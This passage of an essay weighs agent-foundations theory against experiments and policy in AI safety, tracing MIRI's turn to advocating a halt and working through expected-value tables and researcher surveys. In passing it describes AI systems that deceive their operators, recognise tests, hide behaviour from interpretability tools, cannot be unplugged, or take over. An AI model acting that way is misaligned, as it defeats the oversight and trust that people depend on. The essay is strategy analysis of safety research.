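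The deconfusion argument for agent theory still holds in part even if progress is gradual. Its claim that alignment is hopeless without such theory is hard to maintain if experiments also make people less confused, as the researcher Richard Ngo has argued. But experiments don't supply every missing concept, such as what would count as deception inside a network, and ideas from agent theory might help with those. They would also help overseers in Kidd's moratorium. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher and critic of MIRI's approach, objects that an imprecise theory is reliable only for things it describes directly. Researchers would have to use agent theory to draw useful conclusions about machine learning, and then about the powerful AI that machine learning produces, and he expects too much to go wrong in those steps. His objection is weaker for concepts that apply directly to AI, such as why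 people may be unable to simply unplug it.

Expecting gradual progress most weakens the argument that agent theory is valuable for precise specification. That argument requires developers to build an AI from a theory of rationality, but they will keep training neural networks if progress continues without a change in kind. Researchers would need an AI winter or a long moratorium to have time to develop the theory, and steady progress on Epoch's index since 2024 shows no sign of a winter.

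Prediction would be useful at any pace of progress, because it applies to whatever AI people happen to build. It is also the most ambitious goal, since the theory has to work for every design, whereas a theory for building safe AI has to work for only one. Wentworth has said he is working towards it and thinks it is achievable. Kosoy answered that analysing arbitrary programs is almost always intractable, so a theorist needs some constraints on how people design the agent. ARC's agenda resembles prediction with such constraints, because it covers only neural networks and assumes that researchers can watch them train.

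Part of the disagreement comes from different standards of success. According to a note on Issa Rice's wiki, defenders of the work point to Turing and Shannon, whose theories clarified whole subjects, while critics ask whether complete descriptions of ideal reasoning have been useful in machine learning. The defenders' standard is enough to show that the work has some value, but someone who expects gradual progress has good reason to apply the critics' standard when choosing between projects, because other research is already producing results on actual models.

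Even people who don't expect to need agent theory can want some of it as insurance. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a response to Dewey's assessment, quotes Krakovna's argument that MIRI's research is useful because it relies on assumptions that no other group is exploring. Dewey also favoured supporting some of the work, because few others would fund it and his funding would therefore make a real difference if the work turned out to matter. But it attracted fewer new researchers to AI safety than other projects did. He thought MIRI was already about large enough to keep testing whether the approach could work, and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

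## When extreme pessimism lowers the value of agent theory

People who expect gradual progress rate agent theory low because they think other methods will probably be enough. Some of the most pessimistic researchers also give it low priority, but because they doubt anyone will find a theory in time. People between these positions value agent theory most, since they expect ordinary methods to fail and think a theory is within reach.

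Adding a desperate world to the earlier example of easy and hard worlds can show this reversal. In that example, an extra project in agent theory raised the chance of success by 0.0001 in the easy world and 0.0015 in the hard one. In the desperate world, people certainly need a theory, but the project raises the chance of finding it in time by only 0.0001. If developers would use the theory half the time, the project raises the chance of success there by 1 × 0.0001 × 0.5, or 0.00005. A moderate pessimist who gives the easy, hard and desperate worlds probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10% values the project at about 0.0011. An extreme pessimist who gives them 1%, 9% and 90% values it at about 0.00018, a sixth as much. An optimist who gives the easy world 90% and the hard one 10% values it more than the extreme pessimist does, at 0.00024.

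### Three kinds of pessimism

A person who says that theory will not save us may mean that the problem is too hard for present-day humans, that there is too little time, or that developers would not use the results. People often confuse these beliefs because they all lower the value of theory. But they lower different factors in the product N × F × U, and different events would raise those factors again.

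| Belief | Effect on the value of theory | What could restore the value |
|---|---|---|
| Present-day humans cannot solve the problem | F is near zero however long they work | More capable researchers |
| There is too little time | F is small before the deadline | A halt to AI development, or many more researchers |
| Developers would not use the results | U is near zero | Rules that make them use it, or a theory that suits how they already build AI |

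Two questions help distinguish these beliefs. The first is whether today's kind of theorist would probably succeed if all work on advanced AI stopped for fifty years. Someone who answers yes is worried about time, and someone who answers no thinks the problem is too hard. The second is whether the leading companies would adopt a complete theory published tomorrow, even if this meant abandoning their current designs. Someone who answers no should expect little from theory even after such a pause, unless the companies' incentives also change.

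A high estimate of the risk doesn't show which of these beliefs a person holds. In 2014, when agent theory was MIRI's main work, the Financial Times reported that Soares saw only a 5% chance of anyone building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate later rose above 10% for a while and fell again. So a low chance of success did not by itself turn him away from theory. He also had to come to believe that most of the remaining hope was elsewhere.

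### How MIRI changed its strategy

MIRI recounts in its January 2024 strategy update that Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and the organization turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in reasoning well and preventing human extinction, and in 2013 it began to concentrate on agent foundations.

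According to the history on MIRI's website, its leaders saw in 2017 how AI projects were progressing and attracting money, and became more concerned that smarter-than-human AI might arrive relatively soon. So they began a set of engineering-heavy research projects while continuing the mathematics.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that this new push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was describing the projects that began in 2017, not agent theory itself. But according to the website, MIRI's leaders had also become pessimistic that any existing research, at MIRI or elsewhere in the field, would produce useful results in time. Over the next two years, MIRI maintained its agent foundations team but did not try to expand it. It also published several accounts of why it thought the situation was so bad.

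In January 2024, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, made the change of priorities public in an update that listed three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, communication with a broad audience, and research. He expected policy and communication to come before research because MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because governments and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff, who now found it more plausible that people could build an AI able to destroy the world with few or no new algorithms. Policy work still seemed very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan MIRI knew of.

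A footnote to the update cites a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, in which the median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one researcher said 52. Soares's century of theoretical work, or 300 to 600 researcher-years, would take 33 to 67 people nine years if it could be divided evenly among them. So a deadline of nine years doesn't make theory hopeless unless the work can't be divided, suitable people are very hard to find, or the problem is too hard for them.

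Yudkowsky also expected companies to ignore warnings. In a scenario he described in April 2022, a DeepMind researcher finds signs that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers ask what they can do, learn that nobody knows, and continue because rivals are close behind. He thought that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later. A theory of how to repair the system would answer the managers' question, but it might not help if the repair took longer than the rivals needed to catch up.

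Not everyone at MIRI shared its leaders' views. In a survey from about 2021, five of its researchers put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five people are too few to represent the organization, but a researcher who puts the chance of success at 30% is on a much steeper part of the logistic curve than one who puts it at 2%.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme, recorded her dissent in another footnote to the 2024 update. She agreed MIRI could contribute to policy in the short term but thought its greater long-term strength was research. She wanted it to hire more experimental researchers and use its experience with agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that could support regulation, such as safety standards. In her view, scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies lacked strong technical arguments more than they lacked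 philosophical ones. She also expected scientific consensus and influence on companies to achieve more in the next one to three years than substantial regulation would.

Thiergart's plan partly answers the worry that nobody would use a theory. A company might not rebuild its systems around a theory of agency, but a regulator could use ideas from one to decide what the company has to test. This would require much less than a complete theory. But it would not prevent disaster if Yudkowsky is right that every test people can survive differs from the situation that matters.

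MIRI has since moved further in the direction she opposed. At the end of 2024, it announced that it still supported some alignment research, but that alignment research in general had gone far too slowly (MIRI 2024). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 agenda by members of its staff, considers several possible futures and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one, in which countries build an "off switch" for dangerous AI projects and then halt development. MIRI's newsletter *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and described the organization's work since 2024 as informing policymakers and the public of the need for a global halt.

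By late 2026, the six newest updates listed on MIRI's website all concerned policy or public communication. They included a statement by Aaron Scher that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf, and a memo arguing that AI agents will soon be able to operate without people, so nobody could simply unplug them. Lack of money doesn't explain why MIRI has not returned to theory, since *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported that $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, together with the fundraiser, had roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

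### Enhancing human intelligence first

The clearest statement that alignment is too hard for present-day humans is also in a footnote to MIRI's 2024 update. Soares and Yudkowsky both believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They think people should instead enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading (running a person's mind on a computer), and then let the smarter people work out alignment. According to the footnote, others at MIRI had different levels of hope.

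Soares also preferred this route because success at enhancing or emulating a human mind would be much easier to recognize than a solution to alignment. If governments halted AI until it was safe, officials would have to decide when to lift the halt, and they might not be able to judge a proposed solution. He also considered the risks of enhancement and emulation far lower. The enhanced people could provide some of the benefits that others hope to get from AI, including help in preventing human extinction.

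This proposal lowers the value of doing theory now, but the enhanced people would still need to understand how minds keep their goals as they become more capable, and might well study this mathematically. Today's work could give them a head start, though perhaps a small one. If enhanced researchers worked ten times as effectively, 1,000 researcher-years of theory now would save them only 100.

Enhancement also needs more time than theory does. A child born with enhanced abilities would need more than twenty years to become a researcher, and nobody can upload a human mind yet. With a nine-year deadline, both would come too late. In the discussion of the update on the Effective Altruism Forum, a participant quoted a scenario in which the world gains the needed time by coordinating to prevent powerful AI for long enough to develop enhancement, uploading or some other way out of humanity's fragile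 period.

The footnote is hard to reconcile with Soares's 2022 comparison of alignment to other scientific fields that people have mastered. He may think people could master alignment if they could recover from their mistakes, but not on a first critical try. Someone answering for MIRI in the comments on the 2024 update noted that Soares, unlike Yudkowsky, had not flatly called alignment extremely difficult, and that Soares might be less surprised by a breakthrough. If the difficulty comes mostly from having only one try, smarter researchers would help, but so would better tests and a long time for researchers to check each other's work.

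### Death With Dignity

Yudkowsky's best-known statement of extreme pessimism is "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", published on 1 April 2022. The announcement was an April Fool's joke, but his pessimism was serious. He thought survival was so unlikely that doubling the chance would still leave it near zero. Since few people can stay motivated by such a small change, he proposed that they aim to help humanity die with a little more dignity. He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds earned one bit.

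Yudkowsky did not claim that each bit was equally valuable. He wrote that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when the chance of survival seemed around 50%, because effort mattered most then. By 2022 he allowed himself to try a little less hard.

Measuring progress in bits also doesn't change which project is best, because if two projects start from the same overall chance of survival, the one that raises the chance more also raises the log odds more. But counting bits separately in each possible world and then averaging them can favor the wrong project. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, with survival chances of 0.001% and 40%. A theoretical project multiplies the odds by 1,000 in the nearly hopeless world, and an experimental one raises the chance in the other from 40% to 50%. Averaged over the two worlds, the theoretical project adds about 5 bits and the experimental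 one 0.3. But the theoretical project raises the overall chance from 20% to only about 20.5%, while the experimental one raises it to 25%. Yudkowsky's definition avoids this mistake because it refers to humanity's overall odds, which the theoretical project improves by about 0.04 bits and the experimental one by about 0.4.

### The warning against convenient worlds

In the same post, Yudkowsky imagined someone with a clever scheme for saving the world who admits it will almost certainly fail. This person argues that everyone will die anyway if the scheme can't work, so people should act as if it will work. Yudkowsky rejected this argument because people who reason this way rarely stop at one convenient assumption, and after a few they are planning for a world that has almost no chance of being real. He thought a person could use the argument only once, even if it were valid. He also objected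 that such schemes take people and money from more realistic work, and that many do active harm.

Assuming that the convenient world is real is different from giving extra attention to worlds where work can help, because it leaves out the world's probability. In the example of the extreme pessimist, three-quarters of the value of agent theory came from a world to which she gave only 9%, but she made no mistake, because she multiplied the gain in that world by its probability. Suppose agent theory would add 1 percentage point to the chance of survival in a world that has a 2% probability, and a campaign for a halt would add 0.1 points in every world. Someone who assumes the convenient world would value theory ten times as much as the campaign. With the probability included, theory adds 0.02 points, and the campaign is five times as valuable.

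This counts against some defences of agent theory. A theorist might say that people are doomed if AI arrives within ten years, so she will assume it arrives later. She might then assume that today's researchers can find the theory, that it will describe the AI people actually build, and that developers will use it. If each of these four assumptions has a 30% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.8%. She can still have good reasons to work on theory, but the work has to be valuable enough to make up for that low probability.

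The same warning applies to much of the research that competes with theory. Someone who works on today's models may assume that no sharp left turn will happen, that any deceptive AI will be clumsy at first, and that companies will act on bad test results. MIRI wrote in its 2024 update that most alignment research either left the central difficulties alone or assumed them away, and it acknowledged a lack of progress in its own work too. If MIRI is right, agent theory at least starts from the difficult case. The warning therefore doesn't favour either kind of research in general. Theorists usually make convenient assumptions about how much time they have and whether their work will be used, while experimenters make them about the AI, so both have to work out how probable their own assumptions are.

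Yudkowsky advised preparing for unexpected good news. He thought that if humanity survived, it would be because people stayed realistic about their situation until some part of it proved easier than expected, and then had the resources to take advantage. Preparing for this doesn't necessarily mean doing agent theory. In a 2021 conversation, his example was a trustworthy team that could run large machine-learning projects without publishing them, which he thought people would plausibly need to exploit any such surprise. But he also said that Christiano was one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas. He considered all of Christiano's ideas wrong, yet thought that with ten more people like him, something might go right. So even at his most pessimistic, he saw some value in having more theorists with original ideas.

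### Playing to your outs

The forum user landfish accepted Yudkowsky's goal but proposed a different slogan in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. A player who is far behind should plan around drawing one of them, even if this is unlikely, instead of trying to lose by less. Landfish considered this the same strategy as Yudkowsky's but found the new slogan more motivating, because "dying with dignity" usually means accepting death.

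Landfish also tried to distinguish this from planning for convenient worlds. Any successful plan probably needs several things to go right. Someone can work on one of them without believing that the others are likely, as long as human survival depends on it. If survival requires a halt, a theory and developers willing to use the theory, with independent chances of 10%, 10% and 50%, the chance of getting all three is 0.5%. Raising the chance of a theory from 10% to 20% raises the total to 1%, and so does doubling the chance of a halt.

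This is a good defence of agent theory if a theory is necessary (N is close to 1), but a much weaker one if people could also survive by other means. It should persuade an extreme pessimist more than a moderate one, because she is surer that nothing else will work. She may still prefer a different necessary step, such as the halt, if it is easier to improve.

Commenters on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objected that a card player can often work out the outs, meaning the cards that would win the game, while nobody knows the equivalent for AI. A player with 40 cards left, two of which would win, has a 5% chance on the next draw, but a person who lists two ways to survive AI may be wrong about both and may have missed many others. One commenter feared that people would see a reckless plan to buy time as an out because they had silently assumed that nobody would find anything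 better. Another imagined a hundred people each playing to a different out and getting in each other's way.

Landfish answered that a shortage of good plans was a larger problem than dangerous plans, and reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure. Landfish didn't know of any outs, but was working on things that an out might require. For someone with no complete plan, agent theory is probably best described the same way. A clear concept of a goal could be useful in several different plans, including ones nobody has thought of yet, while a detailed method for one AI design would help only in plans that use that design.

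### Whether progress could be sudden

The main argument against MIRI's pessimism about theory came from a commenter on MIRI's 2024 update, who thought that people might solve technical alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years and perhaps much sooner. The commenter estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches to the problem, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Their lack of success is therefore weak evidence that the problem is too hard for unenhanced humans.

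Some invented numbers show how weak the evidence from past failures could be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that present-day people can solve the problem, and that if they can, each original attempt has a 2% chance of success. The chance that 15 independent attempts all fail is then 0.98¹⁵, or 74%, so their failure lowers the probability that people can solve the problem from 50% to 42%. If the 15 people share so many assumptions that they have made only three independent attempts, it falls only to 48%. But if each attempt had a 20% chance, 15 independent failures would lower it to about 3%. The failures are therefore much stronger evidence for someone who thought in 2013 that the research was promising than for someone who always thought it unlikely to succeed.

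The commenter compared alignment to physics in the late nineteenth century. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never gave up absolute rest, even after Einstein published. To people with the wrong concepts, a hard problem can look impossible. Progress may then appear suddenly, as it did with Einstein's papers of 1905, Newton's early work on gravity and calculus, and Darwin's *Origin of Species*. The commenter worried that MIRI was too sure of its own basic concepts and wanted more people to develop independent approaches.

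These cases show that ideas can change quickly, but not how often this happens, because we forget many of the subjects in which nobody found the missing idea. Discoveries can also look more sudden than they were. Darwin worked on his theory for about twenty years before he published it. And even if one person found a new idea about agency in a few months, it might take years to check without measurements to compare it with.

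The possibility of sudden progress is still a good reason to doubt forecasts that extend the past pace of research, including Soares's estimate of a century. It is also a reason to support a few more theorists with different backgrounds rather than add people to existing projects, because attempts that share an assumption may all fail together.

### A halt and theory as complements

MIRI's policy work and its older research have the same eventual purpose. In 2024, MIRI proposed an agreement under which governments would halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood the relevant phenomena drastically better and could keep such systems away from malicious or careless users. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, described a halt long enough for the world to find a realistic path forward. A halt prevents disaster while it lasts, but someone still has to find that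 path.

A halt and theoretical work are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. Suppose theory can prevent disaster only if today's researchers are able to find it (20% likely), they have enough time (10%), and developers use it (30%). Recruiting better researchers, which raises the first probability from 20% to 30%, adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance that theory prevents disaster. If a halt has raised the chance of having enough time to 60%, the same recruiting adds 1.8 points. The halt makes theoretical work six times as valuable, and better theorists make a halt more valuable in the same way.

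Cotton-Barratt's box model implies that more time can lower the value of an extra researcher, because other people will do more work before the deadline. The result changes if the theory needs a large minimum amount of work. Suppose it needs between 5,000 and a million researcher-years, and the field would do 1,000 without a halt and 10,000 with one. An extra 100 researcher-years would achieve nothing without the halt, but with it they would have a chance of ln(1.01)/ln(200), or 0.19%, of completing the theory. So a halt adds most to the value of theory for the people who are most pessimistic about how much work it requires.

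People also have to prepare for a halt before it begins, especially if it might end early. Suppose a halt lasts ten years and the number of theorists doubles every two years. A field that starts with 10 people would do about 900 researcher-years of work, and one that starts with 40 would do about 3,600. If the halt has a 10% chance of happening, the 30 extra people would add about 270 researcher-years on average. That would be worthwhile if training them takes only a few years each. The benefit of training them early would be smaller if many physicists and mathematicians could join as soon as the halt began, or if AI systems built before the halt could do most of the work. Kidd's argument for training overseers before a moratorium depends on similar guesses.

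Fast progress in theory would also weaken the case for a halt. In the comments on MIRI's 2024 update, the person answering for MIRI said they would be much less eager for government intervention if they didn't expect alignment to come too late. Another commenter worried that if MIRI talked mainly about how hard alignment is, it would lose credibility when other researchers made progress, or seemed to. People outside the field might not be able to tell real progress from apparent progress, so an overstated theoretical result could make a halt less likely without making AI safer.

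They also compete for people and money, but the tradeoff differs from person to person. A gifted mathematician may be a poor lobbyist, and Altair stays with theory for a similar reason. MIRI's choice is reasonable for an organization with a bestselling book and access to policymakers, but it doesn't follow that every agent theorist should make the same choice.

Extreme pessimists about theory need a halt to AI training more than anyone, but some doubt they will get one. In October 2026 Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reported that Soares put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 50%, called for a halt to the training of general-purpose AI, and did not consider extinction inevitable. If he thinks a lasting halt is possible, some of his remaining hope depends on what people do during it, so he has a reason to want a few theorists at work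 before it starts.

Christiano thinks an AI takeover would be about 50% likely if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and that they should probably slow down now. He still works on ARC's theory because he doesn't think it is too hard for present-day researchers.

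## A worked comparison of three sets of beliefs

The sum over possible worlds can show how much people's ratings of agent theory differ because of their beliefs alone. The three imagined researchers in this example agree about what each kind of work would achieve in each world and differ only in how likely they think each world is. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

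In world A, iteration suffices because developers can see their systems fail and repair them, and what they learn carries over to stronger systems. In world B, iteration fails, but researchers can find a theory that prevents disaster before the first critical try. In world C, iteration fails and nobody can find the theory in time. This can happen even if alignment isn't extraordinarily hard. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that alignment is probably easier than the Apollo programme was, but answers "Very likely not" on whether people will finish in time.

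One unit of work takes the same resources whether it goes to agent theory, to experiments on existing models, or to policy, such as campaigning for a halt to AI development. The table shows how many percentage points one unit adds to the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

| Kind of work | World A: iteration suffices | World B: theory can arrive in time | World C: theory cannot arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|
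| Agent theory | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Experiments | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Policy | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Agent theory adds a little in world A because clearer concepts help experimenters. It adds much more in world B, where people need the theory and few are looking for it. The experiments include work on model organisms, which Transformer describes as toy environments where researchers can study misalignment in real models and measure how well remedies work. This work gives developers the practice they need in world A. In world B, it still catches some failures and gives theorists something to explain. Policy makes companies somewhat more careful in worlds A and B, but it matters most in world C, where people can avoid disaster only by not building the AI yet.

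Multiplying each gain by the probability of its world and adding the results gives these values:

| Researcher | Probability of A, B and C | Agent theory | Experiments | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects gradual progress | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Expects a sharp left turn | 10%, 60%, 30% | 1.21 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Extreme pessimist | 5%, 5%, 90% | 0.105 | 0.065 | 0.48 |

The row for the researcher who expects a sharp left turn works out as follows:

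Agent theory = 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.60 × 2 + 0.30 × 0 = 1.21

Experiments = 0.10 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.3 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.28

Policy = 0.10 × 0.3 + 0.60 × 0.3 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.36

### What the results show

The three researchers agree on every entry in the table of gains, but each ranks a different kind of work first. The value of agent theory varies by a factor of more than eleven among them, compared with one and a half for policy. Policy never ranks last, because it does some good in every world.

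The extreme pessimist still ranks theory above experiments. She thinks both are nearly worthless, but she considers worlds A and B equally likely, and theory gains more in B than experiments gain in A. Her 90% for world C doesn't affect this comparison because neither kind of work achieves anything there. If *a* and *b* are the probabilities of worlds A and B, theory is worth more than experiments when

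0.1*a* + 2*b* > *a* + 0.3*b*

which simplifies to *b* > 0.53*a*. Theory therefore comes out ahead of experiments once world B is a little more than half as likely as world A. If world C stays at 10%, the two are equal when world B reaches about 31%, and each is then worth about 0.68 points. The researcher who expects gradual progress would have to triple her probability for world B to reach that point.

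For the pessimist, theory and experiments are both worth less than policy, which is the position MIRI's leaders took when they turned to policy. But if governments agreed to a long halt, and this moved 30 points of her probability from world C to world B, her probabilities would be 5%, 35% and 60%. Theory would then be worth about 0.7 points, compared with 0.42 for policy and 0.155 for experiments. Theory is worth as much as policy when world B reaches 22%, so any shift of more than 17 points would put theory first.

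The extreme pessimist need not wait for the halt to prefer theory if theoretical work done now would keep its value. If the halt has probability *h*, theory has an expected value of 0.105 + 0.6*h* to her and policy has an expected value of 0.48 − 0.06*h*. The two are equal when *h* is about 57%. She should already prefer theory if she thinks a long halt is more likely than that, though few people this pessimistic are also that hopeful about governments.

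If someone finds all three researchers equally credible, giving each set of beliefs a weight of one third produces probabilities of about 32%, 25% and 43%. Theory is then worth 0.53 points, and experiments and policy are each worth 0.39. Theory is worth the most even though only one of the three researchers would choose it, because its 2-point gain in world B is by far the largest entry in the table.

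These values apply to the next unit of work, so they don't imply that everyone should do the same thing. Suppose the gain from theory in world B is inversely proportional to the total amount of theoretical work, and the other gains stay the same. The researcher who expects a sharp left turn would want agent theory to grow to about 3.4 times its present size before she put the next unit into policy.

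### The gains each side would dispute

Critics of agent theory would question the 2 points it gains in world B. The table shows how large that gain would have to be for theory to match each alternative.

| Researcher | Gain at which theory equals experiments | Gain at which theory equals policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expects gradual progress | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Expects a sharp left turn | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Extreme pessimist | 1.2 | 9.5 |

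The researcher who expects a sharp left turn could cut the gain to less than a third of its value and still rank theory first. No plausible increase would make theory the first choice of either of the other two researchers. For the researcher who expects gradual progress, the order of theory and policy is less secure, since a rise from 2 to 2.4 would make them equal.

But a cut of more than two-thirds is easy to justify. The 2 points could come from a 4-point rise in the chance of finding the theory and a 50% chance that developers then use it. A critic might accept the first number but put the chance of use at 10%, expecting companies to keep training neural networks the way they know. That cuts its value by four-fifths. Even for someone who gives world B a 60% probability, agent theory is then worth only 0.24 points, less than either experiments or policy. Dewey's doubts about MIRI's research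 lowered his rating in much the same way.

Advocates of experiments would question the 0.3 points that experiments gain in world B. In the researcher's row for a sharp left turn, experiments would have to gain 1.85 points in that world to equal theory overall, nearly as much as theory gains there. In the pessimist's row, they would need 1.1 points. Someone could reach such numbers by arguing that people will find the theory through experiments, which is close to what supporters of the science of deep learning believe.

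Lowering the 0.3 changes less, because none of the three researchers would change her ranking even if experiments gained nothing in world B. Some evidence suggests that many people would lower it, since experiments can't teach much about a system that hides its motives. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports a 2026 poll by a group that works on giving AI compassion for all sentient beings. Of the community members who voted on the question, 84% agreed that deceptive AI will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools for inspecting its internal workings. A panel of 14 researchers was much closer to evenly split, and one panellist expected such hiding only if developers trained hard against the tools. Both groups were probably unrepresentative, since the panel had an unusual interest in animal welfare and the voters chose to take part.

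The probabilities of the worlds also depend on how two beliefs go together. A person might think there is a 50% chance that iteration fails and a 50% chance that researchers can find a theory in time. This doesn't settle the probability of world B, which requires both. The table shows three ways to fill in the missing number:

| Chance of finding the theory in time if iteration fails | Probability of A, B and C | Agent theory | Experiments | Policy |
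|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50%, 10%, 40% | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 50%, 40%, 10% | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The low estimate of the chance of finding the theory if iteration fails is reasonable when the same problem stops both kinds of research. A sharp left turn could defeat ordinary methods and also arrive before theorists are ready, and minds too strange to study by experiment may also be too strange to describe mathematically. The high estimate is reasonable when iteration fails for reasons that don't hinder theoretical work, such as an AI that recognizes every test. The researcher who expects a sharp left turn assumed a two-thirds chance, but she would still put theory first at any chance above about 24%.

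### Disagreements about the worlds and about the work

A disagreement is about which world we are in if people would rate the work alike once they agreed on how likely each world is. The three imagined researchers differ only in this way. The same is true of disputes over whether alignment will survive a sharp left turn, whether findings about weak systems transfer to strong ones, and how long people have before the first critical try.

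A disagreement is about agent theory itself if it would remain after people agreed on the probabilities. For example, people might dispute whether theorems about ideal agents apply to trained networks, whether companies would use those theorems, and whether another theorist would find anything that current theorists would miss. Two researchers might both give world B a 60% probability, yet one might rate agent theory at 1.21 and the other at 0.24.

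The difficulty of producing a theory in time depends partly on the deadline, which is a fact about the world, and partly on how fast theorists work, which depends on how many there are and how good their ideas are. Recruiting better theorists could therefore move probability from C to B, as a halt could.

Transfer tests would help resolve disagreements about alignment difficulty and sudden capability gains, while successful predictions by theorists would help more with disagreements about how useful agent theory is.

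*Big Picture AI Safety*, an interview study, asked experts to imagine that the safety community had prevented an existential catastrophe from AI, and to say what the community did. If the community had done one unit of each kind of work, the researcher who expects a sharp left turn should give a probability of 1.21/(1.21 + 0.28 + 0.36), or 65%, that theory made the difference. The pessimist should give policy 74%. Each answer combines all the beliefs in the calculation, so we couldn't tell whether someone who answered "policy" doubted that theory could arrive in time or doubted that anyone would use it.

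### What surveys of researchers show

No survey has asked researchers for all the numbers in this calculation, but several have asked about parts of it. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes a 2024 questionnaire answered by about 125 alignment researchers. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what models can and will do, and about interpretability. Prosaic methods such as removing deception came next, then plans to have AI solve the alignment problem. The researchers were least enthusiastic about theoretical approaches, a category that included corrigibility and provably safe designs.

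The same researchers generally did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem. They also did not expect human-level general AI within five years, and roughly two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. In the calculation, people can think present methods are failing and still value theory least. Someone who gives worlds A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 15% and 45% thinks iteration will probably fail, but still values experiments at 0.45 points, policy at 0.39 and theory at 0.34. Experiments score highest because world B is less than half as likely as world A.

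Berg and colleagues suspected instead that researchers liked evaluations and interpretability because these offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress, and they cautioned against concluding that people should stop doing theory. Their own company pursues neglected approaches, so they had an interest in this view. They recruited nearly all respondents through a post on LessWrong, and most were under 30, so the results may not represent senior researchers.

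O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed ratings in *Expert Survey*. They invited 515 researchers and received answers from 53 between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who described themselves worked in academia. Respondents rated areas they knew from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey team ranked the 76 areas with enough ratings by multiplying each area's two average scores.

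| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 | 9 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 4.07 | 3.86 | 22 | 14 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 53 | 10 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 59 | 11 |
| Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 2.67 | 3.33 | 68 | 3 |

In the formula for the value of agent theory, importance roughly corresponds to N, the chance that people need the theory, and tractability to F, the effect of extra work on the chance of finding it. The definition of importance assumes that someone implements the solution, so the ratings leave out U, the chance that developers use it. Respondents rated agent theory lower than model organisms on both scales, with a larger gap in tractability, but still above the midpoint of 3.

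Theory of deep learning was rated below agent theory, which is surprising if it is the more practical of the two. But only three people rated it, and the survey disfavoured research that takes more than two years to pay off. Its threshold for severe harm was more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Many harms of that size could happen in a world where iteration works, so the ratings are weaker evidence about extinction.

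People can also consider a problem hard and important without giving it priority. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed AI researchers in general. Of the respondents, 57% thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI and 54% considered it at least very important, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems. In the formula, this would correspond to a high N and a low F.

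Leaders of AI safety organizations tend to favour policy over any technical research. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers in February 2026 from 59 people attending a conference on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their median date for a 50% chance of AI able to automate over 90% of jobs was 2033. Asked to choose up to three areas that should receive significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. Advocacy, policy and corporate advocacy ranked highest.

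A median risk of 25% is far from extreme pessimism, so these leaders probably have reasons for favouring policy other than thinking technical work is hopeless. They may expect larger gains from policy than those in the table. The researcher who expects gradual progress would put policy first if policy gained about 0.94 points in world A instead of 0.3. The leaders also worried about people using AI to seize power, which alignment research wouldn't prevent. And the question was about extra resources, so someone could think technical research is valuable but already well funded.

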